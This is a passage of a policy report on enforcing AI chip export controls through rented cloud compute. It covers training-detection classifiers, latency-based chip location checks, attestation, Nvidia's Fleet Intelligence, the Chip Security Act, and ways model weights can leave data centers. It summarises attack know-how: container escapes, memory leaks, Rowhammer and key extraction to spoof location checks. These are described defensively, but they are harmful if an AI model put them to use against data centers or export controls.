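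This problem can be hard to see in published accuracy figures, because training is common in the experiments. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 62 percent of all runs were training, as were 97 percent of the runs their classifier flagged. In the example above, their classifier would, with the same error rates, flag about 20 true cases and 305 honest tenants, so only 6 percent of its alarms would be correct.

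Repeating the test can produce more false alarms. If a random 1 percent of honest tenants were flagged each month, about 11 percent would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the same unusual jobs would probably trigger the alarm repeatedly, and the provider could investigate them once and record the result.

A provider can avoid most false alarms by examining only its large tenants. If 200 of the 10,000 tenants rent enough chips to train a large model, and all 20 true cases are among them, the same classifier flags 19 true cases and about two others. Heim and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the provider first identifies which of its hardware could train a frontier model, then asks the customers using it to declare their purpose. The provider uses the classifier to check the declarations, and staff follow up where the result is uncertain.

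The provider also has to choose how sensitive to make the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms to catch every case, while a cloud company would rather not accuse paying customers. If a law required monitoring but let providers choose the setting, they would probably choose the less sensitive one.

### Confidentiality and customer trust

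Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving because it never touches a customer's code, data or weights. That is an advantage over inspecting the customer's files, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical measurements exposed a model's design and even its weights. Readings taken once a second contain far less detail than readings taken 10 million times a second, so a provider that only wants to recognize training has good reason to use the slower rate. It could also keep the classifier's result and delete the readings.

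Many providers would collect little new data, but they would use what they collect differently. A customer that accepts power measurements for maintenance may object to the provider using them as evidence against it. Heim and colleagues want providers to explain in their terms of service what data they collect, how they store it and what they use it for.

Foreign customers may worry more about who else can get the information a provider collects. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used foreign-intelligence law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence work. A customer that distrusts either government could move to a provider that monitors less. Confidential computing could reassure some customers about their code and data, but the provider would still see how many chips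 they used.

### What the export rules depend on

To apply the main threshold in the November 2026 rule, a data center needs to know only how much computing power a tenant rents and who owns the tenant, not what the tenant is running.

The rule's exception for commercial recommender systems does depend on what kind of work the tenant is running. But detecting training wouldn't show that a tenant was misusing the exception, because recommender systems need training too. The provider would need a classifier that could tell recommender systems from other models. The MIT results suggest that this may be possible, but the 2026 experiments tested only whether a job was training, inference or something else.

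Classification also can't show who a model is for. This matters because the rule, as Jones Day notes, extends to training models for restricted companies. Training a language model for a hospital in Singapore could produce the same power use, network traffic and checkpoints as training one for a bank in Shenzhen. Even a perfect classifier would label both jobs as training, and the data center's operator would have to learn about the bank from the tenant or from the tenant's contracts or payments.

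## What can the chips themselves prove?

Checking a chip's location can catch smuggling but not rental, because a rented chip is where it should be. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an Italian news report on Nvidia's tracking software, points out that knowing where a chip is doesn't establish who uses its computing power. Even location reports every minute from the 2,304 chips that INF Tech rented in Jakarta would have shown only that the chips were in Jakarta.

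The Megaspeed investigation shows the limits of location reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren said on 3 December that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up at a data center project in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Reliable location reports could confirm or refute that claim, but they could not show whether Chinese tenants were using the chips that stayed in Malaysia.

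### Locating a chip by its response time

*Chip Wall*, a law journal note (Shao, 2026), describes three ways to locate a chip remotely. The chip can report its own position, for example from GPS. An investigator can infer the position from the chip's network connection. Or a server can measure how long the chip takes to respond. An operator can feed a chip false GPS signals or disguise its network address, but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so the response time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

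Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how the third method works. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip. The chip's response includes proof of its identity, and the server measures the round trip. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

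greatest distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km.

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be just across the border in Johor. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a response from there would take about 20 milliseconds at best. A response in 10 milliseconds rules Hainan out. A response in 30 milliseconds proves much less, because the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, or in Johor on a congested network. An operator can delay responses to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but can't make it seem closer.

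The message should contain a random number for the chip to sign with a secret key, so that nobody can prepare the response in advance. A smuggler who left a relay in Johor would gain nothing, since the relay would have to wait for the signature from the chip in China. However, the time the chip takes to sign weakens the test. If signing takes 20 milliseconds, the formula gives a maximum distance of 2,000 km even for a chip in the next room. The server's operators can subtract the signing time only if they know that no chip of that type signs faster.

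In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, IAPS considers this method much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export enforcement. It estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft.

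A chip has to be switched on and connected before it can respond. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that the method therefore offers little visibility during shipping and storage. The boxed Nvidia equipment that worried US officials in Malaysia in 2024 could not have responded, whether it was about to be installed or shipped onward. IAPS suggests using response times as a first screen and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when something looks wrong. However, an operator can stage a video tour or fake one with AI. A central register of chips would help investigators identify those that had never responded.

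### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. Under the legislation, chipmakers would have to keep track of where their advanced AI chips are and tell the government about any that they think prohibited users have obtained, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*.

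A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defense bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December 2026, the Act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

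Earlier versions of the bill set different deadlines. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes one that required location verification within 180 days, followed by a study of further security features. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025 gave the Commerce Department up to a year and limited the requirement to technology that was "feasible and appropriate" at the time of enactment.

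The Act may not require much of the chips themselves. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists site inspections and sworn statements as acceptable alternatives to a signal from the chip. The signal is the hardest of the three to evade, and in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found that it was also the cheapest.

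In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, objected that the requirements were untested and might not be workable. Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but his account is consistent with the products it has since released. Nvidia's chief executive has also softened his opposition to laws against chip diversion, according to a House committee chairman cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*.

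The Act's reporting duty is probably its most relevant part for rentals. CSIS describes the bill as requiring exporters to report credible evidence of "unauthorized use" as well as diversion and tampering. If unauthorized use includes an unlicensed rental to a restricted company, a chipmaker that learned of one would have to tell the government. But it would have to learn of the rental from a customer file or an informant, because the chip's location would look normal.

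### Nvidia's monitoring software

In late 2025 Nvidia announced an optional service that lets data center operators monitor the power use, temperature, configuration and faults of their chips. An Nvidia official said the software could also estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

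On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data center chips. Even if all of these were B200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100 equivalents, or just over 1 percent of King's estimate of worldwide sales from 2022 to 2025. *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (CBS News) reports that operators will be able to use the software to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where.

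TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no timetable for the requirement and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits. Nvidia also did not disclose any penalties for neoclouds that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It could presumably refuse to sell them more chips. As announced, the requirement does not cover an American cloud company's data center in Johor. It is unclear whether Nvidia would treat a telecommunications company such as Indosat as a neocloud.

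The operator has considerable control over what Nvidia sees. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that the operator installs a program called an agent on each machine and enrolls the machine with a token. An operator could hide 500 chips by not enrolling them, and someone would have to compare the enrolled chips with sales records to notice. On bare machines, where the tenant controls the operating system, the operator would also need the tenant's cooperation to run the agent.

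Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia could not switch off one of its chips if the software located it in China, although the data might help the company work out how the chip got there.

### How a chip signs a report

A location check is only as good as the chip's proof of identity. Chips provide this through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own identity, firmware or configuration. The process generally has four steps:

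1. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it gives it a secret key that should never leave the chip. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. The chip measures its firmware and settings. Each measurement is a hash, a short number calculated from a file that changes if anybody alters the file.
3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurements. The random number shows that the report is new.
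4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

In Fleet Intelligence, the agent collects the signed measurements and sends them to an Nvidia service, which returns a pass or a fail. According to Nvidia, this happens daily or on demand, but only for Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin. The software can monitor an H100 or H200 but does not attest it. A pass shows that a genuine chip is running firmware Nvidia recognizes. Nvidia describes the signature as covering the chip's configuration. The agent gathers usage figures separately, on a machine the operator or tenant controls.

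Confidential computing uses the same kind of report to protect a tenant from the operator. The server's main processor encrypts the tenant's part of its memory with a key that the operator's software can't read, so an operator that inspects that memory should see only encrypted data. The AI chip blocks outside access to its own memory, and the processor and chip encrypt the data they exchange. Before sending anything valuable, the tenant asks the processor and the chip for signed reports. If the measurements in the reports are right, the tenant releases the key to its data, and the program starts.

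The tenant can pass these reports to an outside verifier, such as BIS or an auditor. The table shows what the verifier could learn from them.

| Question | What a signed report can show |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip of the stated model? | Yes |
| Is its firmware unaltered? | Yes, if the verifier knows the correct measurements |
| Where is the chip? | Roughly, if landmark servers also time its responses |
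| What program did the tenant start? | In confidential mode, its hash, which is informative only if the verifier knows the program |
| How much computing did the tenant do? | Not without a trustworthy meter |
| Who is the tenant, and who owns it? | Nothing |

Nvidia's software may not work well with confidential computing. According to an unofficial copy of Nvidia's installation notes, Fleet Intelligence's attestation applies only to systems that are not in confidential mode. If that is still correct, the daily integrity check would not cover machines whose tenants use the strongest privacy protection.

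### Linking a report to a tenant

To help with rentals, the chip's report would have to include something about the tenant. One way would be for a provider or an independent auditor to check who owns the tenant and give it a digital credential linked to a key that the tenant holds. The tenant would use this key to start work on a chip, and the chip would put the credential's number in its signed reports, along with the times the tenant started and finished.

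An auditor could use these reports to add up the chips that restricted companies used at a data center and compare the total with the November 2026 threshold. If the reports identified tenants by number, the chip supplier could learn the total without seeing the provider's customer list. The operator could not change the records afterward without invalidating the signatures.

The credential would still depend on the original identity check. The unnamed Chinese developer that trained its model in Malaysia could have obtained a credential for its new company in Kuala Lumpur. Every chip would then have signed an accurate report that named the new company but not the developer behind it. A tenant with a valid credential could also run programs for somebody else, and the chip could not detect this.

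A chip's report could also help confirm that a customer is running the workload it declared. Suppose a Chinese retailer tells its provider that it uses 1,000 chips only to recommend products, a use that the November 2026 rule exempts. An auditor could examine the retailer's program once and record its hash. The chips' reports would then show whether the retailer was running that program, which would be more direct evidence than power readings. But the auditor would have to make sure that the approved program could not load and train a different model, and companies that update their software several times a day would need frequent approvals.

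Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 do not go this far. CNAS (2025) wants software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China, and suggests that sellers notify BIS of exports and changes of ownership. Those notices would identify a chip's new owner but not a new renter. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposes easier access to chips in return for verification features. Its example is a type of BIS authorization that required the applicant to be able to verify that chips had stayed in the destination country, a condition that concerned only location. IAPS discusses ways to verify both end users and location, but treats these as separate problems.

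Nvidia may be collecting the missing information another way. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates chips. The article is a second-hand account of a report in The Information. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published any such requirement. If the account is right, Nvidia has a list of customers from the neocloud and a list of chips from Fleet Intelligence, but it hasn't announced a way to match them. Without one, it could know, for example, that a neocloud in Osaka had 10,000 working chips and 12 customers, but not which customer was using which chips.

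### Meters and licenses in the chip

A meter built into a chip could count the operations the chip performs and sign the total. The provider could not then understate the total, and a tenant that controlled the operating system could not change it. The provider's billing records already show how many chips each tenant rented, so the meter would mostly add information about how much the tenant used them.

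Metering could matter for BIS's disputed 50 percent test. Suppose a data center has 1,000 H100s. A Chinese company rents 400 and keeps them busy 90 percent of the time, while other tenants use the remaining 600 at 30 percent. The Chinese company does the work of 360 fully used chips, and the others do the work of 180. It therefore rents 40 percent of the chips but does two-thirds of the computing. If "total compute" means work done, BIS would need something like a meter to apply its test. The 12 million threshold measures access, so a meter alone would not show whether a data center had exceeded it.

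A license goes further than a meter because a chip without a license stops or slows down. An authority would sign a file that names the chip and gives either an expiry date or an allowance of operations for the meter to count down. The chip would check the signature before working. In May 2025 Foster said he wanted to prevent chips from starting up without the proper export license. Tom's Hardware considered this much harder than finding a chip's location. According to Infobae, Foster said in November 2026 that he would introduce a bill the following year requiring each advanced processor to check its license before connecting.

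Such a license would be most useful against smuggling, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its license ran out. It would add less for rentals, because a provider can already cut off a tenant in minutes. It would help there mainly if the provider refused to cut off a tenant, or if BIS renewed licenses only for data centers that reported their tenants. Foster's outline, as reported, does not mention tenants.

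Nvidia objects to any mechanism of this kind. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies that the bill doesn't require a kill switch. In *The Chip Security Act*, the group quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

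That is a good answer for the Act but not for Foster's licenses, which are meant to stop unlicensed chips. The main risk with licensing lies in the authority's signing key. Supporters could say that Nvidia's warning was about secret backdoors, and that engineers could publish and test a license check like any other security feature, but publishing the design would not remove that risk. A thief who stole the key could issue licenses to every smuggled chip, and an outage at the authority could stop chips in hospitals and banks. Year-long licenses would make outages less dangerous but would also let a smuggled chip run for up to a year.

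Foreign buyers may object even if the security is sound, because a license would let the US government decide whether their data centers keep working. China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies.

### When the operator is under suspicion

Researchers with physical access to servers have broken some confidential computing systems and sometimes recovered secret keys used to sign reports. Manufacturers often treat such attacks as outside what their products protect against because they assume the data center's owner keeps intruders out. But in an export investigation, the owner may be the suspect and can work on the machines undisturbed for years.

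If an operator in Johor extracted the keys from its AI chips, it could ship the chips to Shenzhen and keep the keys on an ordinary computer in Johor. A landmark server in Singapore would receive valid signatures within a millisecond or two, and the location check would pass. If each chip has its own key, the operator would have to repeat the attack for every chip it moved, which would be a serious obstacle for a shipment of 2,000. An operator that kept its chips in Johor could instead attack the main processor of the server housing them and forge reports about the software running on the chips.

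Investigators would need evidence from sources other than the operator. An inspector could choose racks at random and compare the serial numbers of the chips there with those of the enrolled chips. The electricity company's bills would show a drop if thousands of chips had left the building. A manufacturer can revoke a key once it knows somebody has extracted it, but the operator has no reason to report the theft.

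An operator helping a tenant hide its identity doesn't need to break any of this technology, because the chips can stay in their racks and sign truthful reports about their location and firmware.

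## How can model weights leave a rented data center?

The tenant that trained a model can download the weights. Another tenant on a shared machine can break through the isolation between tenants and steal a copy. The data center's operator or the host country's government can also take one. A tenant that downloads its own model isn't stealing, so the only objection is on export policy grounds. In the other cases, the weights are taken without the consent of the model's owner, which may be an American company renting abroad.

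### A tenant takes its own model home

A finished model is tiny compared with the equipment that produces it. Its size is the number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each:

2.8 × 10¹² × 1 byte = 2.8 terabytes

A model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up about 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits per weight, which fits on one portable drive. Storing each weight in 16 bits doubles the size, and using 4 bits halves it. Copying the 8-bit version takes about 37 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and 2.6 days over a 100-megabit-per-second one. The engineers who flew 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia needed 60 drives, but they could have carried a model of this size home on one drive.

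Chips are much harder to move than model weights. The 4,500 Blackwell chips that Will DePue estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K3 would fill 63 racks, each weighing more than a tonne. Customs officers can count racks, and a manufacturer has a record of every chip it sold, but nobody keeps a similar record of files.

A control on exporting weights would be much weaker than one on chips, because the provider would have to identify the model among the tenant's other downloads, such as test results, backups and data. The tenant can also encrypt the file or split it into pieces, and the provider normally has no right to inspect the contents.

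Copying model weights also costs almost nothing, so even if officials stop nine of ten copies, the buyer still gets the whole model and can make more. With chips, stopping half of a smuggler's supply halves the computing power the buyer gets.

A Chinese developer may not need to bring its model back to China. It can leave the weights in Malaysia, run the model there and answer users in China over the internet, although it has to keep paying rent. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download. DePue could look for traces of Blackwell chips in models from DeepSeek and Moonshot because the developers had released the weights.

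A control on model weights can take effect only once the weights exist, and by then the tenant has already used the computing power. A chip control takes effect before training begins and also limits the next model.

A legal duty at this point would mostly restrain tenants that are willing to comply, but it could still do some good. Large companies with business in the United States may obey a rule they could easily break, and a provider that must ask where a model is going will sometimes get a revealing answer.

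### Another tenant reaches the weights

A company that stores an unpublished model in a shared cloud relies on the provider to prevent other customers from accessing it. This separation, called isolation, consists of several barriers.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor divides a physical server into several virtual machines, so a tenant with full control of its own still has to get past the hypervisor to reach another tenant's. A container is a lighter package that holds a program and the files it needs. Containers on the same machine share the core of one operating system, and a flaw in that core, or in the software that sets up the containers, can expose all of them.

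Clearing memory protects tenants from whoever uses the hardware next. The provider, or the chip's own software, has to erase what the previous program left in the chip's memory, including the small, fast memories beside its processing units. The provider also has to wipe the drives and check the server's firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system.

Network separation means that switches and network cards carry a tenant's traffic only between that tenant's machines and services. Without this separation, a tenant might reach another tenant's storage even if the two never shared a chip.

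How much tenants share depends on the service. A developer that rents whole eight-chip servers usually doesn't share the chips with other tenants, but it may share the network, the storage and the provider's management software. Tenants share the most in services that run many customers' models on a common pool of machines.

#### Failures in container software and shared services

Researchers have found flaws in each of these barriers. Several of the most serious were in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets programs in containers use AI chips. In September 2024 the cloud-security company Wiz disclosed a flaw that let a hostile container reach the host machine's files. Nvidia's first fix, in version 1.16.2, was incomplete, and the company closed the remaining gap in version 1.17.4 in February 2025.

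That July, Wiz disclosed another flaw, NVIDIAScape, which could give a hostile container full control of the host. On a shared machine, an attacker could then have copied or altered the other customers' models. Nvidia fixed this one in version 1.17.8. Wiz estimated that 37 percent of cloud environments contained a vulnerable version. Many of these were probably a single company's own machines, with no outside tenant to attack, so the figure overstates how many models a stranger could have reached. Wiz advised providers to supplement containers with a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

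Wiz also found weaknesses in how AI services separated their customers. In 2024 it reported that a customer of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, could have accessed other customers' data on a shared cluster. It reported a similar problem at Replicate, another hosting service, and both companies fixed the problems after Wiz contacted them. These cases are closer to weight theft than most laboratory attacks are, because customers had put private models on the same systems.

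#### Data left behind and data that leaks

In January 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that some graphics chips did not clear their fast local memory between programs. Its researchers, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf, called the flaw LeftoverLocals and found it in chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not in Nvidia's. On one AMD chip, the flaw leaked about 181 megabytes for each question put to a small language model. That was enough to reconstruct the model's answers to another user, which falls far short of copying a large model. The manufacturers' fixes included software updates, firmware patches and changes to newer chips.

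Virtual machines can also leak data. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack on AMD processors and some older Intel ones. It let a rented virtual machine read the memory of the software hosting it, at about 32 bytes a second on one AMD design. Linux developers released a fix that clears certain processor records before the host's software runs again.

At 32 bytes a second, copying 2.8 terabytes would take about 2,800 years. But a typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, and the researchers found and extracted one in about 13 minutes. A slow leak can therefore matter if the key it exposes decrypts a copy of the model stored elsewhere. Providers can limit the damage by keeping the key and the encrypted file on separate systems.

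#### Induced memory errors

Repeatedly accessing one part of a memory chip can change the contents of neighboring cells. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. In July 2025, Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar at the University of Toronto demonstrated it on an Nvidia A6000 graphics chip with an attack called GPUHammer. Changing a single bit in a model's weights cut its accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent.

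Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which can detect and repair such changes. It slows some AI work on the A6000 by up to 10 percent and uses about 6 percent of the card's memory. The researchers produced no errors on an A100, which has a different type of memory.

The GPUHammer experiment on an A6000 GPU damaged a model without reading it, so it is better evidence of a risk of sabotage than of theft. Memory errors could in principle also expose data if they changed the records that determine which program may use which memory.

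#### When the whole machine is dedicated

Renting a whole machine removes most of these risks, but not the risk that a previous tenant tampered with it. In 2019 the security firm Eclypsium rented a dedicated server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the firmware of its management controller, and returned the server. When the firm rented the same server again, the change was still there. IBM said it would reinstall the firmware before giving a server to the next customer.

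Nobody has publicly confirmed that a neighboring tenant has stolen a frontier model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful thief would leave few traces and the victim would still have its model. Researchers usually publish a flaw after the manufacturer has fixed it, so the public list of flaws shows how often the barriers have failed but gives little information about flaws that only attackers know. A small provider that is slow to install updates may stay exposed long after a fix is available.

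### The operator or its government takes the weights

A data center's operator sets up the barriers between tenants, so it doesn't have to break through them. The operator may be more than one company, and Mondaq notes that different companies can handle physical security and software security. If a local firm supplies the guards and an American cloud company runs the machines, the model's owner has to trust both, because the guards can reach the drives and the cloud company's administrators can reach the software.

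Someone with legitimate access has already leaked a commercial model. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of its older models. Although no data center operator was to blame, the case shows why a developer should care who works for every company that holds a copy of its model.

The standard reference on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization. They identified 38 ways to attack an AI developer and divided attackers into five levels by skill and resources.

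| Attacker level | Typical attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or malicious insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
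| 5 | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND matched these attacker levels with five security levels. A developer at security level 3 can probably stop attackers up to level 3 but not a routine operation by a leading state. RAND thought reaching security level 5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

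These levels are harder to apply to a host government. A small state might have only level 3 hackers, but for less than $10 million its police can enter the data center, its courts can order the operator to cooperate, and its intelligence service can recruit the engineers. A developer choosing a country for its weights should ask what the government could order the operator to do, as well as how good its hackers are.

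Later work has mostly built on RAND's scheme. Since 2025, the SL5 Task Force has been working on turning RAND's highest security level into designs engineers can build. Developers have also adopted some of the measures. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger security for its most capable models, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It did not claim that these protections would stop the most capable state attackers.

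### Which defenses work against whom

No single defense works against all three parties. The table compares four common ones.

| Defense | Tenant copying its own model | Another tenant | Operator or host government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated hardware | No effect | Strong, if the provider resets firmware and separates networks | Little effect |
| Encryption of stored weights | No effect: the tenant has the key | Useful if the key is out of reach | Protects stolen drives, but not a model in use |
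| Limits on outgoing data | Weak: the tenant needs to download its work | Useful against copying large files | Useful only if the operator can't remove them |
| Few staff with access | No effect | Little effect | Useful against insiders, weaker against a government |

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights on a drive but not while the model runs, because the chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights during use, although an operator with unlimited physical access may be able to defeat it.

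Limits on outgoing data work well for a company that only sends text to users, because text is much smaller than weights. A model that produces 100,000 tokens a second across all users, at about four bytes each, needs to send only 400 kilobytes a second. If the company caps outgoing traffic at that rate, copying 2.8 terabytes of weights would take 81 days, even if the thief used the entire connection. A company that sends images or video needs a much higher cap, which protects its weights less.

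The cap only covers the network, so a guard could still carry the weights out on a drive. RAND therefore recommended keeping weights in a few closely monitored places and reducing the number of people who can reach them. In a rented data center, the model's owner also has to control the equipment that enforces the cap, because the cap doesn't protect against the operator if the operator can raise it.

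A Chinese company that rents chips to train its own model may also use all these defenses. They would protect its weights from the operator and from American intelligence agencies, but would not stop the company from moving them to China.

### Classification 4E091

From January 2025 until November 2026, the EAR contained a control on model weights, under classification number 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created the control. Exporting the covered weights would have required a license for every destination.

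According to Hogan Lovells, the classification covered unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) adds that later training, such as fine-tuning, counted toward the total, but that the classification did not necessarily cover a model's design and supporting code. BIS believed no model yet met the criteria but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

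Three kinds of model were exempt:

- models whose weights the developer had published
- unpublished models that had taken less computation to train than the largest published one
- unpublished models built on published ones, if the additional training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher

Because of the exemption for smaller models, the threshold would have risen as larger models were published. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every unpublished model below that level would have become exempt. This makes sense because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a bigger one. But operations are only a rough measure of ability, so a well-designed model trained with less computation could have been better than the published one and still exempt.

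#### Would it have stopped a tenant from taking a model home?

The control could have applied to models trained abroad through a foreign direct product rule, which brings some foreign-made items under US law if they were made with US technology. Mondaq says the rule covered weights trained, fine-tuned or otherwise modified on equipment subject to the EAR, including controlled chips. If a Chinese company had trained a covered model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it would have needed a US license to carry the weights to Beijing. Hogan Lovells says BIS would have denied licenses by default to recipients headquartered outside the allied countries.

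Few rented training runs would have reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even if every chip in DeepSeek's final run for V3 had worked at its peak 8-bit speed throughout, the run would have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Moonshot's estimated 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 would have come closer, but if they were B200s working with 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of peak speed, they would have needed about 286 days to reach it. A company that crossed the threshold could still have removed its weights from the control by publishing them.

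The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also added red flag 28 to the agency's list of warnings for exporters. It addressed companies that rent out computing power to help train a covered model for certain foreign-headquartered customers. According to Hogan Lovells, if the customer was a foreign company's US subsidiary, the provider was supposed to ask whether it planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license itself or tell the customer to get one.

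To receive chips under the rule's exception for allies, a provider in an allied country had to certify that, unless BIS agreed, it would not rent them to companies from outside the allied group for training covered models. This was probably a stronger control than the one on exporting weights, because it applied before training began and the provider could enforce it by refusing the rental.

#### Removal

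BIS never enforced any of this. According to National Law Review, the agency's May 2025 announcement on the Diffusion Rule also covered restrictions on AI models that would have limited rentals to China. Classification 4E091 stayed in the published regulations for another eighteen months. Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule removed it, and Holland & Knight adds that the same rule removed the related foreign direct product rule.

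BIS kept the equivalent rule for chips, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore still be subject to US law, but the rule on weights no longer brings a model trained on that chip in Malaysia under US law.

Removing 4E091 changed little for data centers abroad, since BIS had never enforced it and the November 2026 rule now restricts large rentals by Chinese companies. The removal matters more for data centers in the United States, which the new rule doesn't cover. If BIS had enforced 4E091, a Chinese company's American subsidiary could have trained a covered model there but would have needed a license to send the weights to Shenzhen. Now neither the November 2026 rule nor a specific control on weights applies to that transfer.

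The transfer may still be illegal under the Entity List or the rules on weapons and military intelligence. The Commerce Department also showed in its letter to Anthropic about Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that it is willing to act on particular models without a general classification. Such a letter can cover an American developer whose models officials already know about, but it is less useful against a tenant whose model they don't know about.

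### Models trained for restricted companies

The operative wording of the November 2026 rule, as National Law Review quotes it, concerns access to computing power and does not mention models. However, the rule has often been described as covering models too. Jones Day says that it requires a license when a customer uses remote access to train or supply models "that are provided to D:5 entities."

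The preamble also counts computing power that an unrestricted customer uses to train or provide models for a restricted company. Even then, the license requirement applies to the chips, not the weights.

A supplier needs a license if it knows, before shipping the chips, that a Singaporean company will rent 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model ordered by a Shenzhen bank. If the company instead trains the model for its own use, ends the rental, and sells a copy to the bank a year later, the new data center control, as worded, doesn't cover the sale, because no restricted company was involved when the supplier shipped the chips and the sale itself involves no chips. The old 4E091 would have covered the sale if the model was large enough.

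Cases in between are harder, such as when the Singaporean company expected to find Chinese buyers but had not yet signed a contract with any. A supplier that had seen a sales plan aimed at Chinese banks might have "knowledge" as the EAR broadly defines it. A provider could protect itself by requiring tenants to disclose whom they are training for and to report any later sale of the weights to a restricted company, though it would have few ways to check their answers.

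The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China is more direct and requires that recipients not pass weights to undisclosed users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires the applicant to describe the recipient's physical security. BIS has little chance of checking whether a data center in Shanghai complies with the condition on weights, yet the November 2026 rule has no such condition for a data center in Osaka.

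### Security rules for American data centers abroad

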